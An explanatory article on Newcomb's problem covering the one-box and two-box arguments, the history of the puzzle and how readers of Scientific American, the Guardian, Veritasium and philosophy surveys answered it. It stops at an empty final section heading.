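# How the general public answers Newcomb's problem in popular polls

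## Newcomb's problem and the two arguments people weigh

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how people should choose under uncertainty. A player faces two boxes. One holds $1,000. The other, the opaque box, holds either $1 million or nothing, and the player cannot see which. The player may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor, a being or machine that is almost always right, has already predicted the player's choice. It put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left that box empty if it predicted two-boxing. The player knows these rules and knows that the predictor will not touch the boxes again.

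Magazines, newspapers and video channels have put this question to the public since 1973, and most of their polls lean toward one box, some narrowly and some by a wide margin. Philosophers have argued over it for even longer and still disagree. Both camps start from the same four payoffs:

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
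| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

William Newcomb, a theoretical physicist at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem in 1960 but never published it. *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010) reports that Newcomb, with whom Benford had worked, would take one box because he saw no sense in fighting a God-like being. The Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick heard about the puzzle at a cocktail party from a mutual friend, the Princeton mathematician Martin David Kruskal. Nozick called it "the most consequential party I have attended", according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). He published the problem in 1969 in the essay "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". His 1974 commentary, which fills most of Martin Gardner's *Scientific American* column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, calls the two sides' reasoning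 the expected-utility argument and the dominance argument. It also includes a rule to keep players from getting around the prediction by choosing at random. If the predictor expects the player to decide by a random event, such as a coin toss, it leaves the opaque box empty.

### The expected-utility argument

The predictor has almost certainly foreseen the player's choice. Someone who takes both boxes will therefore almost certainly leave with $1,000, and someone who takes only the opaque box will almost certainly leave with $1 million. By this argument, the player should take only the opaque box.

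The expected value of each choice is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability given that choice. This calculation assumes that the predictor is right with the same probability, c, for either choice and that every dollar counts equally.

One-boxing: c × $1,000,000 + (1 − c) × $0 = $1,000,000c

Two-boxing: c × $1,000 + (1 − c) × $1,001,000 = $1,001,000 − $1,000,000c

The two expected values are equal when 2,000,000c = 1,001,000, that is, at c = 0.5005, so one-boxing has the higher expected value even if the predictor is barely better than a coin toss. At 90 percent accuracy, one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) uses these figures in its worked example. At 99 percent, the values are $990,000 and $11,000.

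The threshold of 0.5005 assumes that every dollar is worth the same to the player. It would be higher for a player who badly needs the first $1,000 and has less use for the rest of a million, though a nearly infallible predictor's accuracy would still exceed it in most cases.

The expected-utility argument for one-boxing also depends on what "accuracy" means. Schmidtz and Wright relay the philosopher Isaac Levi's point that "right 90 percent of the time" might describe how often a forecast comes true, while the calculation needs the chance of each forecast given each choice. Suppose nine people in ten one-box, and a predictor forecasts one-boxing for everybody. Nine in ten of its forecasts come true, but every opaque box contains the million, so the people who take both boxes get $1,001,000. The argument works only if the million is more likely for one-boxers than for two-boxers by over one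 tenth of a percentage point.

### The dominance argument

The argument for two-boxing starts from the fact that the million is either already in the opaque box or not. If it is there, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking one yields $1,000,000. If it is not, taking both yields $1,000 and taking one yields nothing. Two-boxing dominates, in decision theorists' terms, because it pays $1,000 more in each case. On this argument, the player should take both boxes without needing to know which case is real or how accurate the predictor has been.

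Nozick strengthened this argument with a variation in which the far side of the opaque box is transparent and someone has been looking into it for a week. Whether that person sees a million dollars or an empty box, they know the player would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes. If they were the player's friend, they would advise doing so, and the player knows this without hearing from them.

Ian Wells's *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* describes a version in which the player may look inside the opaque box before choosing, or pay a fee to choose without looking. Someone who reasons by expected utility knows that after looking they would take both boxes whatever they saw, since the prediction would no longer give them any information about the contents. They also know that the predictor has probably foreseen this and left the box empty. If the predictor is 90 percent accurate, they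 would pay up to $799,000 not to look, the difference between expected winnings of $900,000 without looking and $101,000 after looking. Wells grants that people who pay the fee still end up richer on average than two-boxers who look for free, even though paying it sounds absurd.

Dominance reasoning can fail, and one-boxers say it fails here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who doesn't study because he reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. He overlooks that studying changes his chance of passing. A natural fix is to allow dominance reasoning only when the probabilities of the possible situations are the same whatever one does. In Newcomb's problem they differ, because the million is far more likely to be there if one takes only one box. Under this restriction, the dominance argument for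 taking both boxes no longer applies, and one-boxing is the better choice.

Nozick considered this rule in his 1969 essay and rejected it, and in Gardner's column he retold the story that had changed his mind. A man knows that his father is either S or T. S died young of a painful hereditary disease, and T did not carry the gene. Whoever inherits the gene also inherits a tendency toward scholarship. The man would mildly prefer an academic career to professional baseball. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to reason that he should choose baseball because doing so would be evidence that T is his father and that he will escape the disease. His choice of career cannot change who his father is. Nozick concluded that dominance reasoning fails only where the act influences the situation, as studying influences an exam result, and that a statistical link alone is no reason to abandon it.

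Nozick did not think the paternity case settled Newcomb's problem by itself. Whatever makes the paternity case easy and Newcomb's problem hard might also be a reason to decide them differently, so anyone who argues from a parallel case needs to explain why one feels clearer than the other. He asked the same of one-boxers who likened the problem to a game in which the player moves first.

### Two decision theories

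A two-boxer can also calculate an expected value, treating the probability p that the million is in the opaque box as fixed, because nothing the player does now can change what is in the box.

One-boxing: $1,000,000p

Two-boxing: $1,001,000p + $1,000(1 − p) = $1,000,000p + $1,000

Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of p. If the predictor is 99 percent accurate, a player who fully expects to take both boxes should put p at about 0.01. That makes two-boxing worth $11,000, the same figure that the expected-utility argument gave. The two methods disagree about what one-boxing would have been worth to this player. It would have been worth $990,000 under the expected-utility argument but only $10,000 under the second method, because this player's opaque box is very probably empty and would have stayed empty.

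Each method belongs to a general theory. Under evidential decision theory, people should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome, so they use the probability of each outcome given the act. This usually leads to one-boxing. Under causal decision theory, they should choose the act with the best effects and ignore what the act merely indicates, which usually leads to two-boxing. The two theories rarely lead to different choices in everyday life, because most acts that signal a good result also help bring it about.

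Evidential decision theory is usually taken to recommend one-boxing, but some philosophers have tried to show that it recommends two-boxing. Causal decision theory would also recommend one-boxing if a choice could cause an earlier prediction (backward causation), because one-boxing would then produce the million. Most statements of the problem are meant to exclude this possibility, but a player has to believe that it is excluded. For Schmidtz and Wright, the answer depends on that belief. They would take both boxes if sure that the choice had no bearing on the contents, and only the opaque box if they could not rule out some influence. On their view, two people could accept the same principles and still answer differently because one of them doubts the problem's stated conditions.

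Wolpert and Benford argue that the two camps are playing different games. One-boxers take the link between choice and forecast as given and then choose, while two-boxers take the chance of each forecast as given and choose independently of it. Nobody can do both at once, so in their view the paradox disappears once the game is specified. A two-boxer can answer that the game is already specified, because the forecast comes first. Wolpert and Benford themselves note that the one-boxer's game, written out in conventional game theory, has the player moving before the predictor, contrary to Newcomb's stipulation.

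### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Suppose two people play once a month for years, one always taking only the opaque box and the other always taking both. The first becomes enormously rich and the second does not. One-boxers taunt two-boxers by asking why they aren't rich if they're so smart. The philosopher David Lewis, who favored taking both boxes, took up this taunt in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981).

Lewis, a two-boxer, accepted that one-boxers tend to end up richer. He replied that two-boxers never had a million to turn down, because the opaque box was already empty when they chose and "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He argued that a good enough predictor who wants to reward irrationality can always make irrational people rich.

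Wells illustrates the reply by replacing the predictor with an observer who looks at the player's eyes and puts in the million if they look blue. If blue-eyed players happen to leave the $1,000 and green-eyed players happen to take both boxes, the blue-eyed players end up richer because they had better opportunities. Nobody would conclude that leaving the $1,000 was clever. A two-boxer in the dialogue that opens *Riches and Rationality* makes the same complaint to her wealthy opponent: "you had more money in front of you".

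The comparison is good but imperfect. People know their eye color before they choose, so they learn nothing new about the box from their choice, and Wells agrees that even evidential decision theory would have them take both boxes. In Newcomb's problem, the choice is evidence about what the box contains. Arif Ahmed, who defends the taunt, builds on this difference, as Jack Spencer explains in *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of a 2018 collection Ahmed edited. Ahmed counts a prize as an opportunity if the player's confidence of getting it varies with what the player intends to do. By that measure, everyone who faces the predictor has the same opportunities, and one-boxers make better use of them. Spencer objects that deluding poor people about their prospects would then be enough to improve their opportunities. The objection has force, since a player facing an empty box does seem worse placed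 than a player facing a full one, whatever either of them believes.

Lewis called the exchange a standoff. He wanted to show that even one-boxers must admit that a predictor can make irrational people rich, but he found that they can consistently deny it. By their standard, a choice that reliably goes with a million dollars is rational for that reason. Lewis tested this by imagining a predictor who promises the million to whoever chooses irrationally by the one-boxers' standard. This promise leads to a contradiction. If one-boxing were irrational, one-boxers would get the million, which would make one-boxing good news and therefore rational. The same happens if two-boxing is irrational. If the two were tied, neither would be irrational, so the predictor would never leave a million, and the extra $1,000 would break the tie. The two-boxer's reply is therefore coherent, but it gives a one-boxer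 no reason to change sides.

One compromise is to judge the choice separately from the disposition behind it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal decision theorist can agree that a person who expects to meet such a predictor should first become someone who takes one box, since that disposition will earn the million. The theorist can still hold that, once the boxes are filled, taking only one gives up $1,000.

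### Nozick's friends and students

Nozick noticed the split before any of this literature existed. In a passage of the 1969 essay that Spencer quotes, he said that he had put the problem to friends and to students in class. Almost all of them found the answer obvious, yet they "seem to divide almost evenly on the problem", each half thinking the other half silly. He gave no count, and these were people he knew or taught, who heard the problem from a philosopher who leaned toward taking both boxes. His informal impression of an academic circle around the 1960s is weak evidence of what a wider public would choose. The letters that Gardner's readers sent in 1973 and the *Guardian*'s 2016 online vote provide actual numbers for comparison. Nozick seems to have wanted such numbers. In a footnote to the essay, he urged readers to try the problem on their own friends or students, and wondered whether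 psychologists might find some trait that goes with each answer.

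## What Scientific American readers answered in 1973

Martin Gardner devoted his July 1973 "Mathematical Games" column in *Scientific American* to Newcomb's problem. (Some reference pages date the column to March 1973, but *Martin Gardner*, the magazine's own list of his columns, has it under July.) *Robert Nozick et le libre arbitre*, a 2026 chapter in French, counts it among the columns that drew the most reaction from readers. Gardner packed the letters into a large carton and left it on Nozick's desk at Harvard. Nozick sent back his comments in October, and Gardner printed them in March 1974.

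### How Gardner put the question

Gardner (1986) reprinted both columns in *Knotted Doughnuts and Other Mathematical Entertainments* and added his later views. The July column begins with free will and mentions William James, John Dewey and Immanuel Kant before introducing the boxes. The predictor is a "superior Being", whom readers could imagine as God, an intelligence from another planet or a supercomputer that probes brains. They had to believe only that its predictions were "almost certainly" correct. Gardner told them to assume that nothing they did now could influence what the Being had done last week.

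He then set out both arguments at length, including the friend who can see into the opaque box. He also told readers what the experts thought. Nozick "halfheartedly" recommended taking both boxes. He tentatively held that a player convinced the predictor never errs should take one box, while a player who thinks it errs even once in 20 billion cases should take both, though he doubted that so small a difference could matter so much.

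Maya Bar-Hillel and Avishai Margalit, of the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, argued that a player cannot outwit the predictor, and so does best to act as if the choice caused the contents of the box, even though it doesn't. They urged people to take one box and "join the millionaire's club". Newcomb and Kruskal also favored one box. Gardner gave no answer in July, but closed by asking whether the paradox might mean that such a predictor is impossible. Undecided readers therefore saw four named people favor one box and one reluctantly favor two, which may have swayed some of the answers.

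### The count

Nozick sorted the first 148 letters from readers who tried to resolve the paradox.

| Answer | Letters | Share of all letters | Share of those choosing a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | 89 | 60% | 71% |
| Take both boxes | 37 | 25% | 29% |
| Cheat in some way | 5 | 3% | – |
| The conditions are impossible or inconsistent | 13 | 9% | – |
| The predictor cannot exist, because assuming it does leads to a contradiction | 4 | 3% | – |

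One-boxers wrote 60 percent of all the letters and 71 percent of the letters that chose a side. The second figure excludes the 22 writers, about one in seven, who would not accept the choice as given, so it is the better one to compare with polls that offer only two answers.

The split is much more lopsided than the near-even one Nozick had noticed among his friends and students. If the letter writers had come from an evenly divided population, a margin as wide as 89 to 37 would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 times. So the gap must come from who answered or how they met the problem, and we can't tell which from the letters. The letters came from readers of a science magazine who cared enough about a puzzle to write to its columnist. Nobody knows which way this self-selection biased the result. One-boxers may have written more often because they thought the answer easy, or two-boxers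 because most of the experts in the column disagreed with them.

The readers who wrote in had also just read a case for each side. Greene and colleagues point out in *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* that such readers were partly reporting which argument they found more persuasive, rather than just their first reaction to the boxes.

A letter count also doesn't measure how firmly people hold their answer. Slate reports Nozick's later view that even resolute two-boxers would take one box if the sure $1,000 shrank to $1, and that nearly all one-boxers would take both if it grew to $900,000. He inferred that nobody is completely confident in either argument. If he was right, the 71 percent figure would have been different with other prize amounts, even among the same readers.

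Slate gives the ratio as 5 to 2 and uses it to argue that the predictor need not be very accurate for the paradox to work. Someone who predicted one-boxing for every reader who chose a side would have been right 71 percent of the time. But Levi warned about this kind of accuracy, which gives nobody a reason to take one box.

### The figure of 652

Greene and colleagues give a larger count. They write that 652 readers responded in 1974 to an invitation to send in their opinion, and that 483 of them (74 percent) chose one box and the rest chose both. They include no source alongside these numbers. Neither number appears in Nozick's report or the two chapters of Gardner's book, and their origin is untraced.

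The nearest match to the 652 figure is Nozick's remark that he had read "more than 650 pages of letters". Someone may have mistaken pages for letters, though this would not explain the 483. A separate, later count is also possible, but it fits poorly with the mail Nozick had. All 652 people chose a side. If 15 percent of all writers refused to, as in Nozick's batch, then 652 choices imply about 766 letters, which is a lot to fit into some 650 pages. The count would probably have to include mail that came after Nozick had finished. Gardner did not encourage more mail, and in March 1974 he asked readers who wished to write again to read Nozick's original essay first.

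Nozick's figures are safer to use because he read the letters and said how he sorted them. The choice matters little for the overall result, since the difference between 71 and 74 percent could easily arise by chance in a sample of 126.

### Reasons for taking one box

The letters are better evidence of how readers reasoned than of what proportion chose each option. Nozick answered them argument by argument in Gardner's March column. Many one-boxers saw the dominance argument as an attempt to outwit the predictor. They said anyone the argument convinced would leave with $1,000, because the predictor would have foreseen that too. Nozick replied that two-boxers expect to get only $1,000 and still think it best to take both boxes. Several two-boxers confirmed this in their letters, lamenting that rational people would do worse than irrational ones.

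Many one-boxers calculated the expected values, arrived at the threshold of 0.5005 and saw no problem. William Riker, a political scientist at the University of Rochester, suggested that the two camps merely value money differently. Nozick did not think this could explain the split. Economists infer how much a person values different sums from their choices among gambles with known odds. Two people could agree about every such gamble, and so value money the same way, and still disagree about the boxes.

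Many writers made the more technical objection that dominance reasoning needs situations whose probabilities are independent of the choice, which a full box and an empty box are not. A different division of the possibilities, according to whether the predictor is right, restores independence:

| | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
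| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

If the predictor is equally reliable for both choices, the probability that it is right doesn't depend on what the player does. Neither choice dominates, because one-boxing pays more if the prediction is right and two-boxing pays more if it is wrong. The player therefore has to weigh the two cases by their probabilities, which gives one-boxing the higher expected payoff.

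Nozick answered with the case that had turned him against this rule, in which a man does not know which of two men is his father. Under the rule, the man would ignore dominance, calculate expected utility and choose baseball over scholarship, because that choice would be a sign that he had not inherited the disease.

The case is a strong objection to the rule as the readers stated it, but a less decisive one to one-boxing. The man presumably already knows that he is drawn to scholarship, so his choice of career would add little to what he can infer about his genes. A player facing the predictor may have no such evidence before choosing. Nozick acknowledged that the case may seem to lack the self-reference of Newcomb's problem, in which the prediction is about the choice the player is making, and said he had other examples that included it more clearly.

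Robert Heppe of Fairfax, Virginia, another one-boxer, thought the problem had the same structure as a game in which the human moves first and openly. A. S. Gilbert of the National Research Council of Canada, also a one-boxer, compared it to a game in which the player acts, an observer tries to communicate the choice to a mind reader in the next room, and the mind reader then guesses. One-boxing is plainly sensible in both games, but the player's act comes before the guess and can influence it, which two-boxers deny is the case in Newcomb's problem. Nozick said that Heppe and Gilbert still had to explain why the original problem seems so much less clear than their versions.

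Mohan Kalelkar, a physicist at Columbia University's Nevis Laboratories, challenged the premise that the million is already either in the box or not. In the two-slit experiment of quantum mechanics, it is false to say that an electron went through one slit or the other. Kalelkar suggested that the full box and the empty box might likewise coexist as possibilities that interfere with each other until the player opens the box. Nozick pointed to his variation in which somebody has already been looking into the box for a week. Kalelkar's account implies that this is a significantly different problem, but it did not seem so to Nozick. He added that even someone who accepts Niels Bohr's interpretation of quantum mechanics still has to decide what to do when other people can already see whether the box is full.

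Several readers thought that if anyone could actually set up the game, we might have to reconsider whether backward causation is impossible. Newcomb had devised a variation to challenge people who thought this way. Both boxes are transparent, and the second holds a slip of paper with a large whole number on it instead of money. The player gets the million only if the number is prime, and may not test it before choosing. The predictor writes a prime if it expects the player to take only the second box. No choice can make a number prime, so the player seems to have no reason to leave the $1,000 in the first box. Nozick did not favor taking only one box, but he thought the variation failed. A believer in backward causation can say that the choice affects which number the predictor wrote, which requires no change in arithmetic.

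### When the predictor made up its mind

Some readers would not answer until they knew when the prediction was made. If it was made before they had heard of the problem, they would take both boxes, since their deliberations could not have affected it. If it was made after they had started thinking, they would try to settle on taking one box so that the predictor could detect this. Some added that they hoped to change their minds at the last minute and take both. Nozick commented that they "gave the predictor too little credit", because a good predictor would foresee the change of mind too.

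Apart from the last-minute switch, these readers followed causal reasoning quite closely. They wanted to one-box only if their thinking could still influence the prediction. A tally of one-boxers and two-boxers doesn't show this, because the same person could be counted as either, depending on a detail the question leaves open. Gardner had suggested that the Being made its prediction a week earlier, but he didn't say whether the player had heard of the problem by then.

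### Reasons for taking both

Two-boxers almost never tried to explain where the other side went wrong. Nozick found one exception, William Bamberger, an economist at Wayne State University. Bamberger wrote that one-boxers compare the average winnings of people who take one box with those of people who take two, when they should compare what a single person would get from each choice. Nozick thought this restated the difficulty, because everyone wants the right probabilities for the individual player, and the dispute is over whether those probabilities should vary with the choice when the choice doesn't affect what is in the boxes.

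Stephen Weiss of Morgantown, West Virginia, tried to reconcile the two arguments by proposing that one maximizes expected winnings and the other maximizes correct decisions. Nozick objected that this doesn't explain why the correct decision isn't the one with the higher expectation.

The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov wrote in a letter that he would take both boxes "without hesitation". He was a determinist, but he thought that any human being worthy of the name would prefer to have free will. If God had foreseen his choice and left the box empty, he would at least have given up a million dollars to cast "a vote, however futile, for free will". If God had predicted wrongly, he would have the million and proof that God is not omniscient. He thought that people who took only the opaque box would get their "damned million" but show that they were willing to be slaves for it.

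Nozick remarked that nobody had sent in the mirror image of this argument, which is that taking only the opaque box either wins a million dollars or shows that the Being is fallible, and both are desirable. The same kind of reasoning can thus support either choice. Asimov's letter also shows that people may choose two boxes for reasons that have little to do with the dominance argument. He cared more about defying the predictor than about the extra $1,000, and opening the column with free will encouraged readers to see the choice that way.

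### Readers who refused the choice

Robert Pitkin, the editor of *American Legion Magazine*, was one of the five who recommended cheating. He imagined Dr. Matrix, a numerologist in Gardner's columns, scanning the boxes with a device and taking only those with money in them. Nozick asked what would prevent the Being from allowing for this. Richard Miles of Los Altos, California, would offer before choosing to sell another person, for $10,000, the contents of whatever he took. Ralph Goodrich of Castle Rock, Colorado, would take only the box with the $1,000, a choice that no theory recommends.

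The readers who called the conditions impossible had more serious objections. George Fredericks, a physicist at the University of Texas, argued that the Being would need to know about every light signal that was going to reach the player's eyes before the choice, and could learn this only through something faster than light. Others said that reliable prediction rules out free will, so the player cannot make the choice the problem asks for. Nozick found this hard to defend, since the Being appears to be predicting choices. He also said that the letters confused predictability with causation. Predictability does not logically imply that earlier events cause our decisions, and decisions with such causes might still be unpredictable, even in principle.

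Gardner himself sympathized with this minority. In his 1986 book he argued that one flawless argument favors taking one box and another favors taking two, so a predictor who is right even 51 percent of the time would create a contradiction and cannot exist. Few one-boxers or two-boxers would agree that both arguments are flawless. Gardner wrote that if he ever faced the boxes, he would suspect a hoax or a badly run experiment and take both. He admitted that he might take only one if he could persuade himself the predictor was real, though he would think the choice irrational. He compared himself to someone who hears that an experiment has proved 91 to be prime and is then asked to put 91 eggs into 13 boxes, seven to a box. He would get a million dollars for every egg left over, or 10 cents if there were none, and he would fill the boxes and take the 10 cents.

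## Online votes and how they differ by audience

In November 2016, Alex Bellos, who writes about puzzles for the British newspaper the *Guardian*, put Newcomb's problem to its readers. They could vote online, whereas Gardner's readers had to write a letter, so the poll could include people with only a passing interest in the question.

The sums were in pounds, and the predictor was a superintelligent being that had never been wrong. Before voting, readers saw a short argument by Arif Ahmed for taking only the opaque box and another by the philosopher David Edmonds for taking both. Bellos gave each side one advocate, whereas most of the experts in Gardner's column had favored taking one box.

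Of the 31,854 votes Bellos counted, 53.5 percent were for one-boxing and 46.5 percent for two-boxing. Edmonds cautioned that *Guardian* readers may not be representative.

Bellos mentioned one other mass survey, which had split 55 percent to 45, but its source is untraced. The letters to *Scientific American* split 71 to 29, which doesn't match. The closest match among earlier surveys is a group of 75 philosophy students who split 53 to 47, but that was not a mass survey.

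### How readers understood the question

A vote with two options doesn't show how the voters understood the problem. Some possible interpretations appeared within days of the *Guardian*'s revival of the puzzle, in a response by the economist John Q (2016) on the academic blog Crooked Timber, *Solving Newcomb’s problem with (possibly non) expected utility theory*. He asked how likely he was ever to meet a being like the one in the puzzle. If the chance were one in ten, he would turn himself into the kind of person who takes only the opaque box, for an expected gain of a tenth of 999,000, or 99,900. But he thought the chance was no better than one in a million, which reduces the expected gain to less than one pound or dollar. He also thought he was just as likely to meet a being that rewards greed, so he wouldn't bother to change himself. If the being in the puzzle did turn up, he would admit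 that he had bet wrong, take both boxes and hope for the best.

In a poll, John Q would count as a two-boxer. But he agrees with many one-boxers that it is better to be disposed to take one box in a world where predictors like the one in Newcomb's problem are common.

Several commenters on his post changed the problem before answering it. Patrick thought a scam far more likely than a being with such powers, and guessed that somebody could alter the contents of the boxes after the choice. In that case, playing along earns the most, and the dominance argument no longer applies. MisterMr treated perfect foresight as information traveling back in time, so that the player's choice causes the prediction even though it happens later. cs would take one box from an infallible being and both from a fallible one, and complained that the puzzle was unclear about which it was. All three could vote for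 one box and still agree with two-boxers about the problem as Nozick described it.

Other commenters focused on the money or the experiment. Evan, who was reasonably well off, leaned toward one box because losing 1,000 wouldn't hurt much, but would take both if broke and hungry. Evan would also take both if the open box held a million and the other might hold a billion, although the ratio is the same. The commenter lemmy caution reversed Asimov's argument, saying that taking one box either makes the player rich or adds to human knowledge about the being.

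Commenters on an academic blog are an even more unusual group than *Guardian* voters, so we can't tell from these replies how common each reading was. The replies do show that someone can argue for taking one box without accepting evidential decision theory, or for taking both while rejecting little of what one-boxers believe.

### The Veritasium poll

One-boxers won by a much wider margin almost ten years later. In March 2026, Veritasium, a YouTube science channel presented by Derek Muller, released a video about the problem, written by Yost and Mebius. *The obvious problem that no one can agree on* reports that more than 24,000 people answered a poll of the channel's audience and that two-thirds of them were one-boxers. It doesn't give an exact count or explain how or when the poll was conducted. The result appears partway through the video, so the respondents must have answered before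 the finished version was released. The wording they saw is unknown, as is whether they had a third option or had read any arguments first.

If the Veritasium poll described the game as the video does, the predictor was a supercomputer that had been right about thousands of people "almost every time" and had made its prediction before the player knew about the problem. Some of Gardner's readers had said they would take both boxes if the prediction was made that early. Others, like cs, would take both from any predictor that can make mistakes. Both details would suggest fewer one-boxers than in the *Guardian* vote, where the being had a perfect record, but the Veritasium poll had more.

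The pleas may account for some of the difference. *Guardian* voters had just read Edmonds's case for two boxes, and the dominance argument may be harder to think of unaided than the fact that one-boxers get rich. One person in the video says the two-boxers' argument makes a lot of sense "once you explain it". But Gardner had explained it at length, and his correspondents still preferred one box by a slightly wider margin than Veritasium's. Perhaps people who follow popular science favour one-boxing more than newspaper readers do, but two polls that differ in so many other ways are weak evidence for this.

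A presenter in the video also changes his mind, for a reason that a yes-or-no poll would not explain. He calls himself "a fervent two boxer" and lists three changes to the game that would make him take one box: his choice might be able to alter the past, he might play repeatedly and build up a reputation, or he might be able to give his word to the computer before it made its prediction. The standard problem allows none of these. He nevertheless switches to one-boxing by the end, after hearing the suggestion that people should live by whatever commitments it would have been good to make in advance, even if they never had the chance to make them. He is now asking what sort of person to be rather than which act pays more, and respondents to either poll could have had either question in mind.

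### Sampling error and self-selection

The gap between the two polls is about 13 percentage points. To see whether chance could produce it, suppose for a moment that both polls were random samples. The standard error of a percentage in a random sample depends on the share p who gave an answer and the number n who responded:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Chance can't explain the 13-point gap between the *Guardian* and Veritasium polls. About 95 percent of random samples land within 1.96 standard errors of the true figure. For the *Guardian*, the standard error is √(0.535 × 0.465/31,854), or 0.28 percentage points, so the margin of error is about 0.55 points either way. With 24,000 responses and a two-thirds share, Veritasium's margin would be about 0.6 points. The margin for the difference between the polls is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins, or about 0.8 points, and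 the gap is about 16 times that.

That calculation accounts only for random sampling error. Bellos and Veritasium each had a self-selected sample, made up of people who followed the newspaper or the channel, noticed the question and cared enough to answer it. The calculation would apply to the British public, for example, if Bellos had picked 31,854 people at random from the whole population and all of them had replied.

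A small difference in how often each side votes is enough to create a majority. If the *Guardian* readers who saw the column were evenly divided, but 11.5 percent of the one-boxers voted and only 10 percent of the two-boxers did, one-boxers would cast 11.5 of every 21.5 votes. That is 53.5 percent, the result Bellos published.

More votes wouldn't make the poll more representative. If a hundred times as many people had seen the column and voted at the same rates, the margin of error would shrink to about 0.055 points, but one-boxers would still have 53.5 percent. A random sample of 1,000 people would be a better guide to what the public thinks, even though its margin of error is about 3 points.

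Veritasium's majority is harder to explain this way. For an evenly divided audience to produce a two-thirds vote for one box, one-boxers would have to be twice as likely to respond as two-boxers. Nobody has measured the response rates, but there is no obvious reason they would differ that much. So the channel's viewers probably lean toward one box, at least on the wording they saw. The poll doesn't show whether people who don't watch science videos lean the same way.

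The two polls also cannot show how much of the gap comes from the audience and how much from the wording, because they differed in both. Separating the two effects would require randomly assigning the two versions within a single audience. Wording can matter, as in *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, where the majority switched to two boxes in a version that did more to rule out backward causation.

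### Philosophers, students and LessWrong

Surveys of narrower groups show how much results can vary by audience. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, surveyed philosophers in 2009 and 2020. LessWrong, an online rationality forum, included the problem in its 2012 reader survey. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, a LessWrong essay, compares the 2009 and 2012 figures, and *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* breaks down the 2020 figures.

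| Group | Year | One box | Both boxes | One-boxers among those choosing a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong readers | 2012 | 726 | 78 | 90% |
| Veritasium audience | 2026 | about 16,000 | about 8,000 | 67% |
| *Guardian* readers | 2016 | about 17,000 | about 14,800 | 53.5% |
| Philosophy undergraduates | 2009 | 40 | 35 | 53% |
| Philosophers | 2020 | 334 | 418 | 44% |
| Philosophy faculty | 2009 | 198 | 292 | 40% |
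| Decision theory specialists | 2009 | 8 | 19 | 30% |
| Decision theory specialists | 2020 | about 10 | about 35 | 22% |

The last column leaves out everyone who didn't choose a side, which is many people in some groups. Of the philosophers who answered the question in 2020, about 31 percent favored one box, 39 percent favored two, and 30 percent gave some other answer. Of the 217 undergraduates, 142 took neither side, and 114 of those said they didn't know the issue well enough. The 75 who did choose are too few to show much, because even if they were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 11 points, and a clear majority could favor either choice.

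In comparable departments, one-boxers made up almost the same share of the philosophers who took a side in the 2009 and 2020 PhilPapers surveys. The overall figure for one-boxing rose from 21 to 31 percent, but only the 2009 figure counts people who skipped the question or were unfamiliar with it. The 2020 survey also went to a much broader group. In departments comparable to those of 2009, 28 percent chose one box in 2020 and 43 percent chose two, so one-boxers made up 39 percent of those who took a side.

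These surveys also have a self-selection problem, since only 23 percent of the 7,685 philosophers on the 2020 list completed the questionnaire. But the organizers knew whom they had invited, so they could look for differences between those who replied and those who didn't. Nobody can do this for Bellos's column, since an unknown number of people saw it without voting.

The share of two-boxers rises from undergraduates to faculty to specialists in decision theory. People who study the arguments may find the case for two boxes more convincing, or people who already think like two-boxers may be more likely to stay in philosophy and specialize in decision theory. The surveys fit both explanations because they compare different people at a single time.

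LessWrong readers favor one-boxing, although they have also seen plenty of decision theory. According to *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, almost every post about decision theory on the forum had either argued for one-boxing or assumed it. In a separate poll there, most respondents were at least 99 percent confident in one-boxing. One commenter attributed this to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's most influential writer, who had argued forcefully that rational people should end up winning. Another had found one-boxing obvious before reading Yudkowsky and suspected that the forum attracts people who already think that way. A third suggested asking people with the same background who had read nothing about the problem on the site, which would be a good way to test these explanations. Without such a comparison, the 90 percent figure mostly shows that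 a community can be nearly unanimous on a question that divides specialists.

The same essay reports a link with religion among the philosophers surveyed in 2009. Most theists with an opinion chose one box, while atheists tended to choose two. The correlation was 0.125 across 655 pairs of answers, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A correlation that large would rarely arise by chance in a sample of this size, but it is weak. The two answers share only about 1.6 percent of their variation, which is the correlation squared.

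One commenter on the essay was not surprised by the religious divide, because they saw two-boxing as relying on one's own power to think and act, and one-boxing as submitting to the supposed power of the predictor. Another thought that two-boxing appeals to people who see themselves as rational, and that atheists and philosophers hold this self-image more strongly. LessWrong readers don't fit either explanation well. Atheism is popular among them and they pride themselves on being rational, yet they one-box more than any other group in the table.

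In 2017, Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein reviewed all the polls and surveys on Newcomb's problem they could find. Philosophers favored two boxes, especially those who specialized in decision theory, while most other groups were more evenly split, with a lean toward one box. The largest samples were the closest to even. A reader at the time could reasonably have concluded that lopsided results came from small or unusual groups and that the general public was split about evenly.

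The Veritasium poll is an exception to that pattern. It is far larger than any of the philosophers' surveys and not much smaller than the *Guardian* vote, yet one-boxers outnumbered two-boxers by two to one. A larger sample reduces random scatter but doesn't in itself bring the result closer to 50 percent. The near-even result of 2016 may therefore reflect who reads the *Guardian*, or what Bellos showed them before they voted, as much as any even division among the public.

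## What experiments found, and what lay answers are taken to show

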